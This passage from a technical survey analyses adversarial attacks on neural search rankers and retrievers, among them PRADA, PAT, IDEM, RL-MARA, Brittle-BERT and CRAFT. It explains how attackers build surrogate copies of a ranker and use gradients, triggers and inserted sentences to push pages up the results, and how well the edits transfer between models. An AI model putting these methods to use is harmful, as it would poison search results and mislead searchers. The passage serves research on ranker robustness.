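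Requiring a trigger to read well usually hurts the ranking, but in this example dropping the fit term made the result worse, so one case is a poor guide to the size of the trade-off. The benefit to the attacker is clearer. Three annotators judged 50 passages for each version and rated 70% of those with complete triggers as normal, compared with 14% when either the fluency term or the fit term was removed.

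PAT relies entirely on the attack transferring from the copy to the victim. The attacker needs the victim's top results for the target query to build the anchor, but doesn't test any draft on the victim.

### A judge of sentences from another model

In PRADA and PAT, the surrogate's gradients guide the choice of words. If the surrogate responds to words that the victim ignores, the attack will choose the wrong words. Chen and colleagues' IDEM avoids some of this risk by using a different model to write candidate sentences. The surrogate is used only to select one of them and its position in the document.

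The writer is BART, an open language model trained to fill gaps in text. IDEM gives it the query, the start of a sentence, a blank and the document:

q ⊕ "It is known that" ____ ⊕ d.

BART fills the blank with words that fit the text on both sides, so the new sentence tends to connect the query to the document and often repeats some of the query's words. For the boot seller, BART might write that waterproof boots keep feet dry on long walks, which fits the page and contains the query. This step does not optimize for rank. IDEM samples repeatedly and keeps up to 100 or 500 sentences, each no longer than 12 words.

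IDEM then tries every sentence at every position in the document, including the start and the end. It scores each version by

α · coherence + (1 − α) · relevance.

IDEM measures relevance as the surrogate's score for the query and the edited document. To measure coherence, it applies the same kind of BERT model that PAT uses to judge fit to the new sentence and each of its neighbours. It rescales both scores to between 0 and 1. A document with five sentences has six positions where a new sentence can go, so 500 candidate sentences produce 3,000 versions for the surrogate to score.

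The weight α can determine which version scores higher. Suppose version A has a coherence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.4, while version B has 0.4 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.60. With α at 0.1, B scores 0.76 and A scores 0.45. Chen and colleagues used 0.5 for Easy-5 documents and 0.1 for Hard-5 documents, which start so far from the query that relevance must take priority.

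The surrogate still matters when IDEM chooses where to put the new sentence. IDEM put it at the very start of 83.9% of the Easy-5 documents with the copy trained on 6,837 queries, 74.1% with the copy trained on 200, and 22.3% with the ranker that had seen none of the victim's lists. Rankers built on BERT-like models tend to give extra weight to the beginning of a document. The two copies apparently learned this preference from the victim's lists, and 200 queries were enough to learn most of it.

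Otherwise, the surrogate mainly has to recognise which sentences contain the query's words or something close to them, which even a mediocre ranker can do. IDEM should therefore depend less on an accurate copy than PRADA or PAT does.

The sentences are also hard to spot. Annotators judged 78% of the documents from the 100-sentence version to be normal, compared with 64% from the 500-sentence version and 69% of the untouched originals. These figures come from 32 documents per method, and the two annotators for each document agreed little more often than chance on the 100-sentence version. The results support the claim that readers struggle to tell the documents apart, but not that IDEM's text looks more natural than the originals.

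While writing, IDEM uses only the query, the document and the surrogate, without querying the victim or needing the result list for the target query. By 2026, attacks relied more on language models. For CRAFT, Bigdeli and colleagues fine-tuned one to write the adversarial text, and they contrast CRAFT with surrogate-based methods.

### A vector space to move through

The dense-retrieval attack of Liu and colleagues, from the team that copied a retriever hidden behind a reranker, aims to get a page past the first stage. Given a document outside the first K candidates, it looks for an edit p such that

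Recall(q, d + p) ≤ K,

where Recall is the document's position in the retriever's own ranking. K was 100 for web documents and 1,000 for short passages.

A dense retriever computes a page's vector without the query, so the attack has to move that vector to another part of the vector space. The attacker collects the documents that the pipeline returns for the query and computes their vectors with the surrogate, which approximates the retriever's vector space. The attacker then tries to change the page so that its vector moves towards theirs and away from its present neighbours.

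The returned documents may fall into several groups. For "waterproof boots", some might be about hiking boots, others about rubber boots and others about waterproofing spray. Pulling one vector towards all of them could leave it between the groups and close to none. The attack therefore uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort web documents into five groups and passages into ten. The centre of each group is called a viewer.

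A small neural network then makes several versions of the page's vector, one for each viewer. Each version is a compromise between the real vector and that viewer. A further term is meant to keep the versions distinct, but the formula as printed rewards versions that resemble each other, which looks like a sign error. The attack also uses the page's nearest neighbours outside the returned set, called counter-viewers, as examples of where the page should not be, and updates them as the page moves.

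The objective compares the two groups:

L = −Σ log [ exp(wᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / (exp(wᵢ·vᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(wᵢ·uⱼ/τ)) ], summed over the viewers i.

Here wᵢ is a version of the page's vector, vᵢ is its viewer and uⱼ is a counter-viewer. The dot product measures similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 1, one viewer has a similarity of 2, and two counter-viewers have similarities of 1 and 0. The viewer's share of the total is 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%, and the loss is 0.41. If an edit raises the similarity to the viewer to 3 and changes nothing else, the share rises to 84% and the loss falls to 0.17.

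The rest of the attack is much like PRADA. It uses the gradient of this loss to find the most important words, shifts their embeddings and looks for synonyms near the shifted vectors. The synonyms must come from the documents returned for the query, so the page's vocabulary becomes more like theirs. The attack also uses a language model to reject any synonym that makes its sentence too unlikely.

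Splitting the vector seems to help. The full method brought 69.9% of a mix of easier and harder web documents into the first 100 candidates, compared with 62.9% for a version that compared each document's single vector with every viewer.

Liu and colleagues adopt PRADA's word-by-word replacement strategy, which in PRADA includes checking the page's rank with the victim, but they don't state whether their attack checks it with the victim or the surrogate. Feedback from the victim would be of little use at first, because a page outside the returned list has no visible rank. If the list stops at 100, for example, the attacker would learn nothing from an edit that moved the page from rank 900 to rank 101.

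### A training environment

The methods described so far start a new search for edits with each pair of query and document. Reinforcement learning instead uses rewards for good outcomes to train a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent needs many attempts, which would be slow and risky to make on a search engine, so these attacks use the surrogate as the training environment. The document is the state, an edit is an action, and the reward depends on how the surrogate scores the edited document.

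Liu and colleagues used this approach in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks* to raise one document for a whole group of related queries. A boot seller would like the same page to rank well for "waterproof boots", "hiking boots for rain" and "boots for wet trails". An edit tailored to one of these might do nothing for the others. Their method, RELEVANT, gives the agent the reward

R = −ξ, if min [s(q, d) − s(q, a)] < 0,

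R = max [s(q, d) − s(q, a)] + N, otherwise.

The minimum and maximum run over the queries in the group. For each query, a is an anchor document that ranks slightly above the page, s is the surrogate's score, ξ is a fixed penalty and N is a bonus for natural text.

For example, suppose the page's leads over its anchors are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 for the three boot queries. The agent receives the penalty because the page fails to pass its anchor for the third query. If the next edit raises the third lead to 0.1, the reward is 0.5 plus the bonus. The agent is rewarded only if the page passes its anchor for every query, and the size of the reward depends on the largest lead. Once the page has passed its anchors, RELEVANT picks new ones further up, so the agent always has a nearby target. A reward based on final rank alone would provide no signal for most edits.

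RELEVANT has two versions. One writes a five-token trigger, one token at a time. The other chooses up to 50 words in the document, one at a time, and replaces them with synonyms. In both, a small neural network makes each choice using the surrogate's gradients for every query in the group, and the surrogate also provides the reward that follows.

In one published example, a hotel page had an average rank of 98.5 across 20 queries about all-inclusive resorts. RELEVANT added "all inclusive resort was" to the start of the page, which improved the average rank to 18.3. PAT, adapted to the same group of queries, produced the trigger "inclusiveb resortrao taxi all", which improved it to 31.6. RELEVANT's trigger is easier to read, but it is little more than the topic's keywords and the word "was".

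Liu and colleagues trained and tested the agent on the same documents and queries, so their results don't show whether a trained agent could handle a new document without further training.

During this practice, the agent gets its rewards from the surrogate and never submits a draft to the victim. Updating the surrogate when the search engine changes means more contact with the victim, but the victim's responses still don't decide whether the agent keeps a particular edit.

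The same group later used reinforcement learning to choose which kinds of edits to make. PRADA changes single words and PAT adds a short run of them, but the best edit for a page may be a mixture. In *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) introduced RL-MARA, which trains agents to combine changes to words, phrases and sentences.

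RL-MARA uses two agents. The first finds the places in the document where a change should affect the ranking most. Existing attacks then propose an edit for each place: PRADA for words, PLAT for phrases, and PAT for sentences. PLAT, originally an attack on text classifiers, uses BART to write alternative phrasings. The second agent selects and orders the edits. The process stops when the changes exceed a fixed budget.

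After each edit, the environment returns the reward

r = −ξ, if the surrogate's score for the document falls,

r = r_att / |p| + β · r_nat, otherwise.

r_att measures the improvement in ranking according to the surrogate, |p| is the number of words the edit touches, and r_nat measures how natural the document still is. For r_nat, ChatGPT rates the document's fluency and its similarity to the original, each from 0 to 1. β sets the weight of naturalness, and the penalty ξ is 1.

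Dividing by |p| keeps long edits from being favored merely for their length. A new ten-word sentence with an r_att of 2.0 contributes 0.2, while a one-word swap with an r_att of 0.5 contributes 0.5. The agent therefore learns to prefer the swap unless the sentence reads much better. The sentence would bring a larger total gain, but it would use ten times as much of the budget.

RL-MARA includes PRADA's word swaps, but its rewards come from the surrogate, not the victim. Liu and colleagues explain that the victim reveals only ranks and that frequent queries to it might arouse suspicion. PRADA faces both problems because it checks the document's rank with the victim after every swap.

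### Pure transfer and live feedback

Most of these methods need to query the victim before the attacker starts writing, either to train the surrogate or to fetch the results for the target query. The table classifies them only by what happens during the writing.

| Method | What the surrogate decides | Does the victim rank drafts during writing? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Which words to replace and which synonyms to try | Yes, after each swap | Transfer plus live feedback |
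| PAT | The next word of the trigger, with two language models | No | Pure transfer |
| IDEM | Which of BART's sentences to insert, and where | No | Pure transfer |
| Multi-view attack | Where to move the page's vector and which words to change | Not stated | Unclear |
| RELEVANT | The gradients and rewards that guide the agent | No | Pure transfer |
| RL-MARA | The ranking part of each reward | No | Pure transfer |

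## Do the documents also fool the system that was copied, and how good must the copy be?

PAT never tests a trigger on the victim before the page goes live, so its results show how much of an attack's effect carries over from the copy to the victim. PRADA's results can't show this, because it uses the victim's responses to choose its edits. IDEM provides the best evidence on how good the copy has to be, because it tests several attacks against one victim using three different surrogates.

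### From the copy to the victim

In Order-Disorder, Liu and colleagues took 100 queries from the 2019 TREC evaluation and attacked the five passages that the victim ranked lowest for each query. They put a six-word trigger in front of each of the 500 passages. The copies were trained on a different set of queries, so the attack had to work on queries outside their training data.

| Triggers written on | Ranked by | Passages that rose | Top 100 | Average gain |
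|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of MiniLM | The copy itself | 96.0% | 25.8% | 486 places |
| Copy of MiniLM | MiniLM | 92.2% | 15.2% | 373 places |
| Copy of MiniLM | BERT-Large | 47.2% | 19.4% | 316 places |
| Copy of BERT-Large | The copy itself | 96.2% | 22.0% | 472 places |
| Copy of BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 93.8% | 21.6% | 417 places |
| Copy of BERT-Large | MiniLM | 92.8% | 6.0% | 269 places |

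For MiniLM, the share of passages in the top 100 fell from 25.8% on the copy to 15.2% on the victim. For BERT-Large, it fell only from 22.0% to 21.6%, a difference of two passages. This is surprising because BERT-Large's copy was less faithful than MiniLM's.

BERT-Large may be easier to fool, since triggers written using the copy of MiniLM put more passages into BERT-Large's top 100 than into MiniLM's own. The BERT-Large result is also odd because fewer than half of the passages rose at all. A passage from the very bottom can fall only a few places, so those that rose must have gained about 670 places on average. Liu and colleagues don't explain why some passages rose so far while most didn't rise.

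The swapped copies show more clearly what copying adds, because the victim stays the same and only the copy changes. Against MiniLM, attacks using its own copy moved 15.2% of the passages into the top 100, while attacks using the other copy moved 6.0%. Against BERT-Large, the figures were 21.6% and 19.4%. Training on the victim's own lists had also raised the top-ten overlap much more for MiniLM than for BERT-Large. With only two victims, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that a copy is more useful when it captures more of what is peculiar to its victim.

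Liu and colleagues also ran PAT on a ranker trained on MS MARCO's public labels, without any of MiniLM's lists. Triggers from this ranker put 2.4% of the passages (12) into MiniLM's top 50, compared with 10.2% (51) for the copy of MiniLM and 3.8% (19) for the copy of BERT-Large. A copy of the wrong ranker was therefore only slightly better than no copy. Some of the gap between 2.4% and 10.2% may come from the quality of the rankers, since the one trained without lists had an MRR@10 of 34.4 and the copy of MiniLM had 38.3.

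### Which figures belong to which triggers

The introduction to Order-Disorder gives higher numbers than these, with nearly 98% of the passages rising and nearly 40% reaching the top 100. These figures match results for triggers made without the fluency and fit terms, but no single victim showed both. Those triggers raised 97.6% of the passages on MiniLM and moved 40.0% into the top 100 on BERT-Large. The paper's discussion of the results also reports that the complete triggers moved 20.4% into MiniLM's top 100, but in the results table that figure is for the version without the fluency term, and the figure for the complete triggers is 15.2%.

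The difference matters because readers can spot the stronger triggers. The last column below gives the share of 50 passages that annotators judged normal.

| Version of PAT | Top 100 on the copy | Top 100 on MiniLM | Judged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.8% | 15.2% | 70% |
| Without the fluency term | 34.2% | 20.4% | 14% |
| Without the fit term | 41.2% | 29.4% | 14% |
| Without either | 39.6% | 33.4% | 12% |

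The two terms seem to hurt the attack in two ways. Fewer of the complete triggers succeed on the copy, and their success rate also drops by a larger proportion on the victim. MiniLM's top-100 rate is 59% of the copy's rate for the complete triggers and 84% for those without either term. One might have expected a larger drop without the terms, since a search with no limits on its language can find strings that exploit the quirks of a single model.

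Another kind of inserted text does seem to lose much of its effect on a different ranker. Semantic collisions are texts that a model scores as relevant to a query although they have nothing to do with it. Liu and colleagues generated some using a BERT ranker that had not been trained on the victims' lists. The most aggressive version gained 658 places on average on that ranker but only 40 on MiniLM. A version designed to read naturally kept more of its effect, gaining 608 places on the first ranker and 154 on MiniLM. PAT may avoid this loss because, even without the fluency and fit terms, it favours words that resemble the query or occur in the top results, which most rankers score highly.

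### How much live feedback contributes

As long as PRADA tests each swap on the victim model, it works almost as well with random shifts of the embeddings as with shifts computed from the surrogate. Random shifts lowered the success rate by two points on web documents, and on short passages Wu and colleagues measured a drop from 91.4% to 90.2%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

The checks can make up for bad suggestions because PRADA can try many swaps. Suppose each swap has an independent 10% chance of raising the page's rank. The probability that at least one of 50 swaps works is then 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. With 20 swaps, the limit for passages, it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. PRADA also discards every swap that fails to improve the rank, so the page can't finish lower than it started.

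The surrogate still plays a part in the version with random shifts, because its gradients determine which words to replace. Choosing the words at random instead caused a larger drop, about eleven points for web documents and four for passages. Wu and colleagues didn't test random words, random shifts and live feedback together, so it is unclear how well an attacker could do with only a list of synonyms and a way to check the rank.

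The surrogate matters much more without the checks, for both passages and web documents. Replacing words with those nearest to the shifted vectors raised 47.8% of the passages when the shift followed the surrogate's gradients, compared with 10.6% when it was random. The two versions differ only in the shift, so this is good evidence that the surrogate's gradients are also useful for attacking the victim.

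It would be wrong, however, to subtract 39.6 from 96.7 and treat the remaining 57 points as the value of live feedback. The version that scored 39.6% differs from the complete attack in three ways:

- The victim doesn't check the swaps.
- The new words don't have to be synonyms.
- The attack replaces every important word, including those where the swap lowers the rank.

Removing the synonym rule could help the attack by allowing more words, or hurt it because the word nearest to a shifted vector may make no sense in the sentence. It also changed the text more, lowering the average similarity between the original and edited passages from 93.2 to 82.6 out of 100. To isolate the effect of feedback, Wu and colleagues would have needed a version that picks synonyms with the surrogate and uses all of them unchecked.

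### One victim and three surrogates

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of how good a copy must be. They repeated each attack on the same victim (MiniLM) and the same 10,000 target documents with three surrogates: the copy made from 6,837 queries, the copy made from 200, and the Natural Questions ranker, which was trained without any of the victim's lists. The table shows the share of Easy-5 documents that reached the victim's top ten.

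| | Copy from 6,837 queries | Copy from 200 queries | Natural Questions ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten overlap with the victim | 73.1% | 41.0% | 27.3% |
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% |
| IDEM, up to 100 sentences | 77.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |
| IDEM, up to 500 sentences | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% |

PAT needs a good copy. With the Natural Questions ranker, 51.1% of its documents rose and the average gain was two places, which is hardly better than chance. On Hard-5 documents, its top-10 rate fell from 6.2% with the best copy to 0.8% and then to zero. The overlap figures are only a rough guide for PAT because it requires a surrogate that produces two numbers per document. Chen and colleagues trained separate models for it on the same data and didn't report how closely those agreed with the victim.

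IDEM with 500 sentences keeps about three quarters of its top-10 rate when the unrelated ranker replaces the best copy. The choice of surrogate matters more for documents that start lower in the ranking. On Hard-5, IDEM's top-10 rate fell from 54.3% to 39.6% with the 200-query copy and 29.1% with the Natural Questions ranker. This is probably partly because the surrogate's relevance score counts for 90% of IDEM's choice on Hard-5 and half on Easy-5.

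One published example shows how IDEM can work with a poor surrogate. The query asks at what age a parent can carry a baby on their back, and the target is a passage about bonding with a baby, which starts at rank 88. With both the best copy and the Natural Questions ranker, IDEM selected the same sentence from the pool of 100, "A child of any age can wear shoes with a sling." It inserted the sentence in different places, but the passage reached rank 9 both times. PAT depends on the surrogate's gradients to build its trigger. With the best copy it produced "about 30 year old babies can carry baby carriers back to age", and the passage rose to rank 2, but with the Natural Questions ranker it produced "for example, may carry twenty cents", and the passage fell to rank 107.

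Raising the pool limit from 100 sentences to 500 increased the Easy-5 top-10 rate by 9.5 points with either copy and by 8.0 points with the unrelated Natural Questions ranker. This is further evidence that even the unrelated ranker chooses sentences well, because a surrogate that picked them more or less at random would gain nothing from a larger pool.

Other parts of IDEM matter as much as the copy. With the best copy and 100 sentences, changing the prompt from "It is known that" to "It is about that" cut the top-10 rate from 77.9% to 60.9%. Reducing the number of training queries from 6,837 to 200 cut it less, to 65.3%. Replacing BART with a version of GPT-2 trained to fill gaps cut the rate to 45.7%, a larger drop than replacing the copy with the Natural Questions ranker caused.

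PRADA's results also change little from one surrogate to another. The share of Easy-5 documents that rose was 77.9%, 69.6% and 71.5% with the three surrogates, in the order of the table. On Hard-5 the Natural Questions ranker did best, at 71.9%, compared with 68.0% for the best copy. This is what one would expect if PRADA's success depends mainly on feedback from the victim. Very few of these documents reached the top ten, so feedback on single-word swaps seems to produce a small rise much more reliably than a large one.

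### Why Brittle-BERT does better with the unrelated ranker

Top-ten overlap alone does not decide how well an attack transfers. Brittle-BERT does better with the unrelated Natural Questions ranker than with the 200-query copy, even though the copy has the higher overlap. On Easy-5, its top-10 rate is 43.4% with the Natural Questions ranker and 33.2% with the copy. The difference is proportionally larger on Hard-5, where the rates are 17.7% and 9.0% and the average gains are 845 and 565 places.

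Brittle-BERT puts a few placeholder tokens at the start of the document and improves them with an algorithm called HotFlip. For a token with embedding e, HotFlip looks for the replacement e′ that minimises

(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the surrogate's loss at that position. This estimates how much each possible swap would change the loss, without running the surrogate on all of them. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the current embedding is (0, 0). A candidate at (−1, 0) has a value of −2 and one at (0, 1) has a value of −1, so HotFlip prefers the first. Brittle-BERT does not require the result to be fluent. With the best copy, one of its triggers contained "aged aged 292,oning worn wear".

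The method follows the surrogate's gradients closely, so it needs gradients that also work on the victim, and the 200-query copy may have poor ones. That copy started as plain BERT and trained on the right task for only about 10,000 steps (two passes over 81,200 triples, at 16 per step). The Natural Questions ranker trained on a related task for more than 230,000 steps (one pass over 3.72 million triples). A lightly trained model may give high scores to words that no other ranker would score highly. In the baby-carrier example, Brittle-BERT's trigger from the 200-query copy included "chestnut beyonce rappers", which has no obvious connection with the query.

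That trigger still reached rank 14, while the one from the Natural Questions ranker reached only rank 58, so this example is the opposite of the average result. Rank-biased overlap offers another possible explanation, because by that measure the Natural Questions ranker is closer to the victim than the 200-query copy is. But it doesn't explain the results for PAT and IDEM, which both reached the top ten less often with the Natural Questions ranker on Easy-5 documents. Neither measure predicts the results of all three attacks.

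The experiment can't settle the question because the three surrogates differ in their agreement with the victim, their accuracy, the type of text they were trained on and the amount of training. A 200-query copy first trained on Natural Questions would have helped separate the effects of these differences.

The search method makes a large difference too. Liu and colleagues used HotFlip with six-word triggers as a baseline, and its average gain on MiniLM was 12 places. Brittle-BERT used the same algorithm with up to 12 tokens, and Chen and colleagues measured an average gain of 966 places on Hard-5 documents with their best copy. The two tests attacked the same victim but used different queries and copies. Brittle-BERT was also slow, taking nearly 800 hours on one graphics processor to attack 5,000 documents, or almost ten minutes each, while IDEM with 100 sentences took 11.3 hours, or about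 eight seconds each.

### What later tests add

Older attacks can perform very differently in a new test, and the surrogate may be one reason. When Bigdeli and colleagues re-tested PAT, 80.1% of the Hard-5 documents rose but only 0.1% reached the top ten. The victim was MiniLM, as in the 2023 experiment. In that experiment, PAT raised 98.0% of documents with the best copy as its surrogate, and 6.2% reached the top ten. With the Natural Questions ranker as the surrogate, the figures were 79.0% and zero, much closer to the re-test. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that attacks guided by a surrogate's gradients get worse as the surrogate and the victim diverge in design or training data. The numbers fit that argument, but the two tests also used different samples of queries.

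Other researchers no longer copy the particular victim. *EMPRA* (2024) writes sentences by moving the embedding of a sentence from the document towards that of the query or a top-ranked text. It then uses a generic ranker, trained on public data, to help choose a sentence and its position, much as IDEM does. Part of EMPRA's case against copying is that a copy takes many queries and a lot of computation, and the attacker has to retrain it if the victim changes. The stand-in also doesn't need to rank as well as the victim. *VerTox* (2026) trained a text generator against one public retriever, and its documents also fooled more accurate models.

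### A copy compared with full access

Chen and colleagues didn't run their attacks with the victim itself as the surrogate, so their results don't show how far the best copy fell short of full access. Wei and colleagues made that comparison for SentAttack, whose victim is a dense retriever. They chose ten target documents of mixed difficulty for each of 300 queries, and wrote the adversarial documents with three models.

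| Model used to write the documents | Web documents in top 10 | Web documents in top 100 | Passages in top 100 | Passages in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own retriever | 38.8% | 77.1% | 34.5% | 68.1% |
| The copy | 35.2% | 74.3% | 32.7% | 65.3% |
| A copy trained without hard negatives | 32.1% | 72.5% | 29.4% | 63.7% |

Attacks built with the copy achieve about nine tenths of the top-10 rate that full access gives, and a larger share of the top-100 rate for web documents. Some of the gap could be noise, because results for the same attack vary by about a point between tables. In their main comparison, Wei and colleagues report 36.1% for the same kind of web documents and 33.9% for passages in the top 100.

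The weaker copy in the last row learned only from the first ten results for each query, with results for other queries as negative examples. Training it required one submission per query instead of 11. An attacker trying to avoid attention could therefore make far fewer submissions at the copying stage and lose only about three percentage points on the strictest measures.

SentAttack relies on the copy more in its second step than in its first. It first pastes in retrieved text, which the copy only helps to select, and then replaces words with synonyms, using the copy's gradients as a guide. On the mixed set of web documents, adding text alone brought 15.8% into the top ten, replacing words alone brought 29.8%, and doing both brought 36.1%. On the hardest documents, the figures were 4.5%, 15.6% and 34.9%.

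The pasted text can't be the whole reason the attack works so well with a copy, because the gradient-based step alone is stronger than the pasting step alone. Wei and colleagues compared using a copy with having full access only for the complete attack, so it is unclear which step is more sensitive to errors in the copy.

Full access is also only a modest advantage because the attack often fails even then. With the victim's own gradients, 61% of the web documents stayed outside the top ten. Similarly, only about a quarter of PAT's complete triggers reached the top 100 on the copy used to guide them. A better copy doesn't help when the search fails to find good words or a rule forbids them.

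Wei and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why a close copy should be enough. Let every vector have length 1, and suppose that the copy's vector for any text lies within a distance δ of the victim's vector for the same text. The similarity between a query and a document can then differ by at most 2δ between the two models. A gain is the difference between two similarities, one before the edit and one after, and each can be off by 2δ. This gives

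gain on the victim ≥ gain on the copy − 4δ.

Wei and colleagues subtract only 2δ, which seems to overlook that the error can enter twice, making the total 4δ. If an edit raises the similarity on the copy from 0.50 to 0.70 and δ is 0.03, subtracting 4δ leaves a guaranteed rise of at least 0.08 on the victim. If δ is 0.05, the formula no longer guarantees any rise.

They assume that δ is small and don't measure it. The training gives no reason to expect a small δ, because the loss depends only on the similarities between the copy's vectors, and rotating them all together leaves those similarities unchanged. A copy could reproduce all of the victim's rankings and still place each text far from the victim's vector for it. The formula would then guarantee nothing, even though every document that rose on the copy would also rise on the victim.

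## Do they fool rankers built differently from the copy?

A search company can replace its reranker at any time, and an attacker who has copied the old one may not notice. In May 2026, Bigdeli and colleagues tested how well adversarial documents still work when the ranker changes by having five different models rank documents from seven attacks.

### Seven attacks on five rankers

MiniLM, DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA are small cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO. Qwen3-Embedding works like a dense retriever, but in this test it only reordered existing candidates. RankZephyr, the language-model reranker with seven billion parameters, is the largest of the five. The 1,000 Easy-5 documents came from MiniLM's rankings for 200 queries, so a tenth of a percentage point is one document.

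| Easy-5 documents in the top ten | MiniLM | DistilRoBERTa | ELECTRA | Qwen3-Embedding | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.2% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| PAT | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9% | 16.1% | 18.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 35.1% | 34.7% | 23.2% | 15.9% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 37.1% | 42.9% | 21.7% | 13.5% |
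| CRAFT | 44.5% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 27.6% | 19.0% |

AttChain uses a language model to rewrite the document in five steps, checking the results against the victim ranker along the way. The CRAFT row shows the better of two versions.

Most attacks have similar success rates on all three cross-encoders. The four attacks that write whole sentences or longer passages lose between a third and a half of their top-10 rate on Qwen3-Embedding, and more than half on RankZephyr. Brittle-BERT, whose triggers make no sense to a reader, does slightly better on the other two cross-encoders than on MiniLM, but gets only six documents into RankZephyr's top ten. PRADA and PAT stay below 3% on every ranker.

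The order is the same on the 2019 TREC queries. CRAFT falls from 79.5% on MiniLM to 41.1% on RankZephyr, IDEM from 63.9% to 23.2%, and Brittle-BERT from 42.1% to 3.7%.

Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that rerankers based on large language models are more robust. Their results support this, but they tested only one such model, and it differs from MiniLM in size, training data and method. Size can't fully explain the robustness, because Qwen3-Embedding has only 0.6 billion parameters and also resists the attacks better than the cross-encoders do.

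The way RankZephyr builds its list may also matter. A cross-encoder scores each page once, so a single inserted sentence can move a page from rank 80 to rank 4. RankZephyr sorts 20 documents at a time, starting at the bottom and moving up ten places after each sort. A page that enters at rank 80 has to finish in the top half of eight sorts in a row to reach the top ten. If it had an 80% chance each time, independently, it would succeed with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. The competing pages also get better as it climbs, and the model reads them alongside it.

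The tables for the other four rankers don't show where the documents ranked before the edits, and a few may already have been in the top ten. PAT's documents fell by 1.1 places on average on RankZephyr, yet 1.1% of them ended up in the top ten and 7.3% in the top 50. Some of those probably started there. This hardly changes the conclusion about CRAFT, but the small differences in the PRADA and PAT rows mean little.

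### When a trigger lowers the rank

The Hard-5 results show that an attack can also backfire.

| Average gain on Hard-5, in places | MiniLM | DistilRoBERTa | ELECTRA | Qwen3-Embedding | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 75.5 | 30.8 | −1.3 | 35.9 | −2.1 |
| PAT | 79.6 | 52.7 | −22.4 | 58.5 | 3.6 |
| Brittle-BERT | 744.5 | 524.6 | 490.5 | 362.5 | 224.1 |
| IDEM | 780.8 | 565.0 | 497.2 | 430.3 | 491.1 |
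| CRAFT | 940.5 | 711.6 | 658.2 | 658.7 | 742.7 |

On ELECTRA, only 40.6% of the documents with a PAT trigger rose in the ranking, and the average document fell 22.4 places. Documents also fell on the TREC queries, by averages of 13.9 and 9.8 places, so the drop is unlikely to be due to one unusual sample.

The 80.1% success rate on MiniLM overstates how well the attack works, because documents at the very bottom have almost no room to fall. The documents were not chosen using ELECTRA, which ranks many of them higher, so they have more room to fall there. ELECTRA's results are therefore a fairer test of whether the trigger helps, and on average it lowers the documents' rank.

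A large average gain can also overstate an attack's success. CRAFT gains more places on average on RankZephyr than on DistilRoBERTa, but it gets only 5.6% of the Hard-5 documents into RankZephyr's top ten, compared with 23.5% for DistilRoBERTa.

### Which surrogate wrote the triggers?

PAT's results are weak evidence that attacks based on imitation don't transfer, because PAT also did badly on MiniLM, where it had worked much better for Chen and colleagues when its surrogate was a close copy. The main text of *Led to Mislead* doesn't name the surrogate used for PRADA or PAT, and says only that the team ran each older attack from its authors' public code, with the published settings.

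The scores themselves give a strong hint. The table sets the two teams' Easy-5 top-10 rates on MiniLM side by side.

| Attack | Chen and colleagues, best copy | Same team, 200-query copy | Same team, Natural Questions ranker | Bigdeli and colleagues, TREC 2019 | Same team, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
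| Brittle-BERT | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% | 42.1% | 12.9% |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% | 63.9% | 32.1% |

On the TREC queries, all four attacks score within 1.5 points of their results with the Natural Questions ranker, which was not trained on any of MiniLM's lists. The Hard-5 results match nearly as well. Brittle-BERT gained 848 places in one test and 845 in the other, and IDEM's top-10 rates were 26.2% and 29.1%. Different queries could produce one such match by chance, but they are unlikely to produce a whole column of them. Bigdeli and colleagues very probably used a surrogate that was either not a copy of MiniLM or a poor copy.

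The MS MARCO scores are lower for a separate reason. The test set has a high share of queries that are hard to attack, which pulls down every attack's score. Bigdeli and colleagues tried to produce strong adversarial examples for 1,000 queries, using MiniLM to judge them. They succeeded for 875 queries and trained CRAFT on 800 of those. The test set consists of the other 75 and all 125 failures, so failures make up 62.5% of the test set, compared with 12.5% of the original pool.

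The filter probably also hides some of the loss between cross-encoders. It picked queries on which MiniLM was hard to fool, and other rankers may not be hard to fool on the same queries. Without the filter, on the 2019 TREC queries, CRAFT lost seven points from MiniLM to DistilRoBERTa and three from MiniLM to ELECTRA. EMPRA lost ten and four. Transfer between these models is still strong despite these losses.

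The CRAFT paper describes a trained generator that needs no access to the victim, but its published algorithm tries each new sentence at each position, runs the ranker on every version, and keeps the one that ranks best. CRAFT's score on MiniLM therefore seems to reflect live feedback from that model. If the versions tested on the other rankers were also selected using MiniLM, as the word "transfer" implies, CRAFT scored almost as well on two other models without feedback from them.

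The comparison is good evidence about attacks that use a stand-in, a language model or feedback from a related ranker. It can't show whether triggers written on a close copy of MiniLM would work on RankZephyr. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 Order-Disorder experiments, where triggers from a copy of MiniLM reached BERT-Large's top 100 slightly more often than they reached MiniLM's. But both of those rankers are BERT-type cross-encoders.

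### From rerankers to dense retrievers

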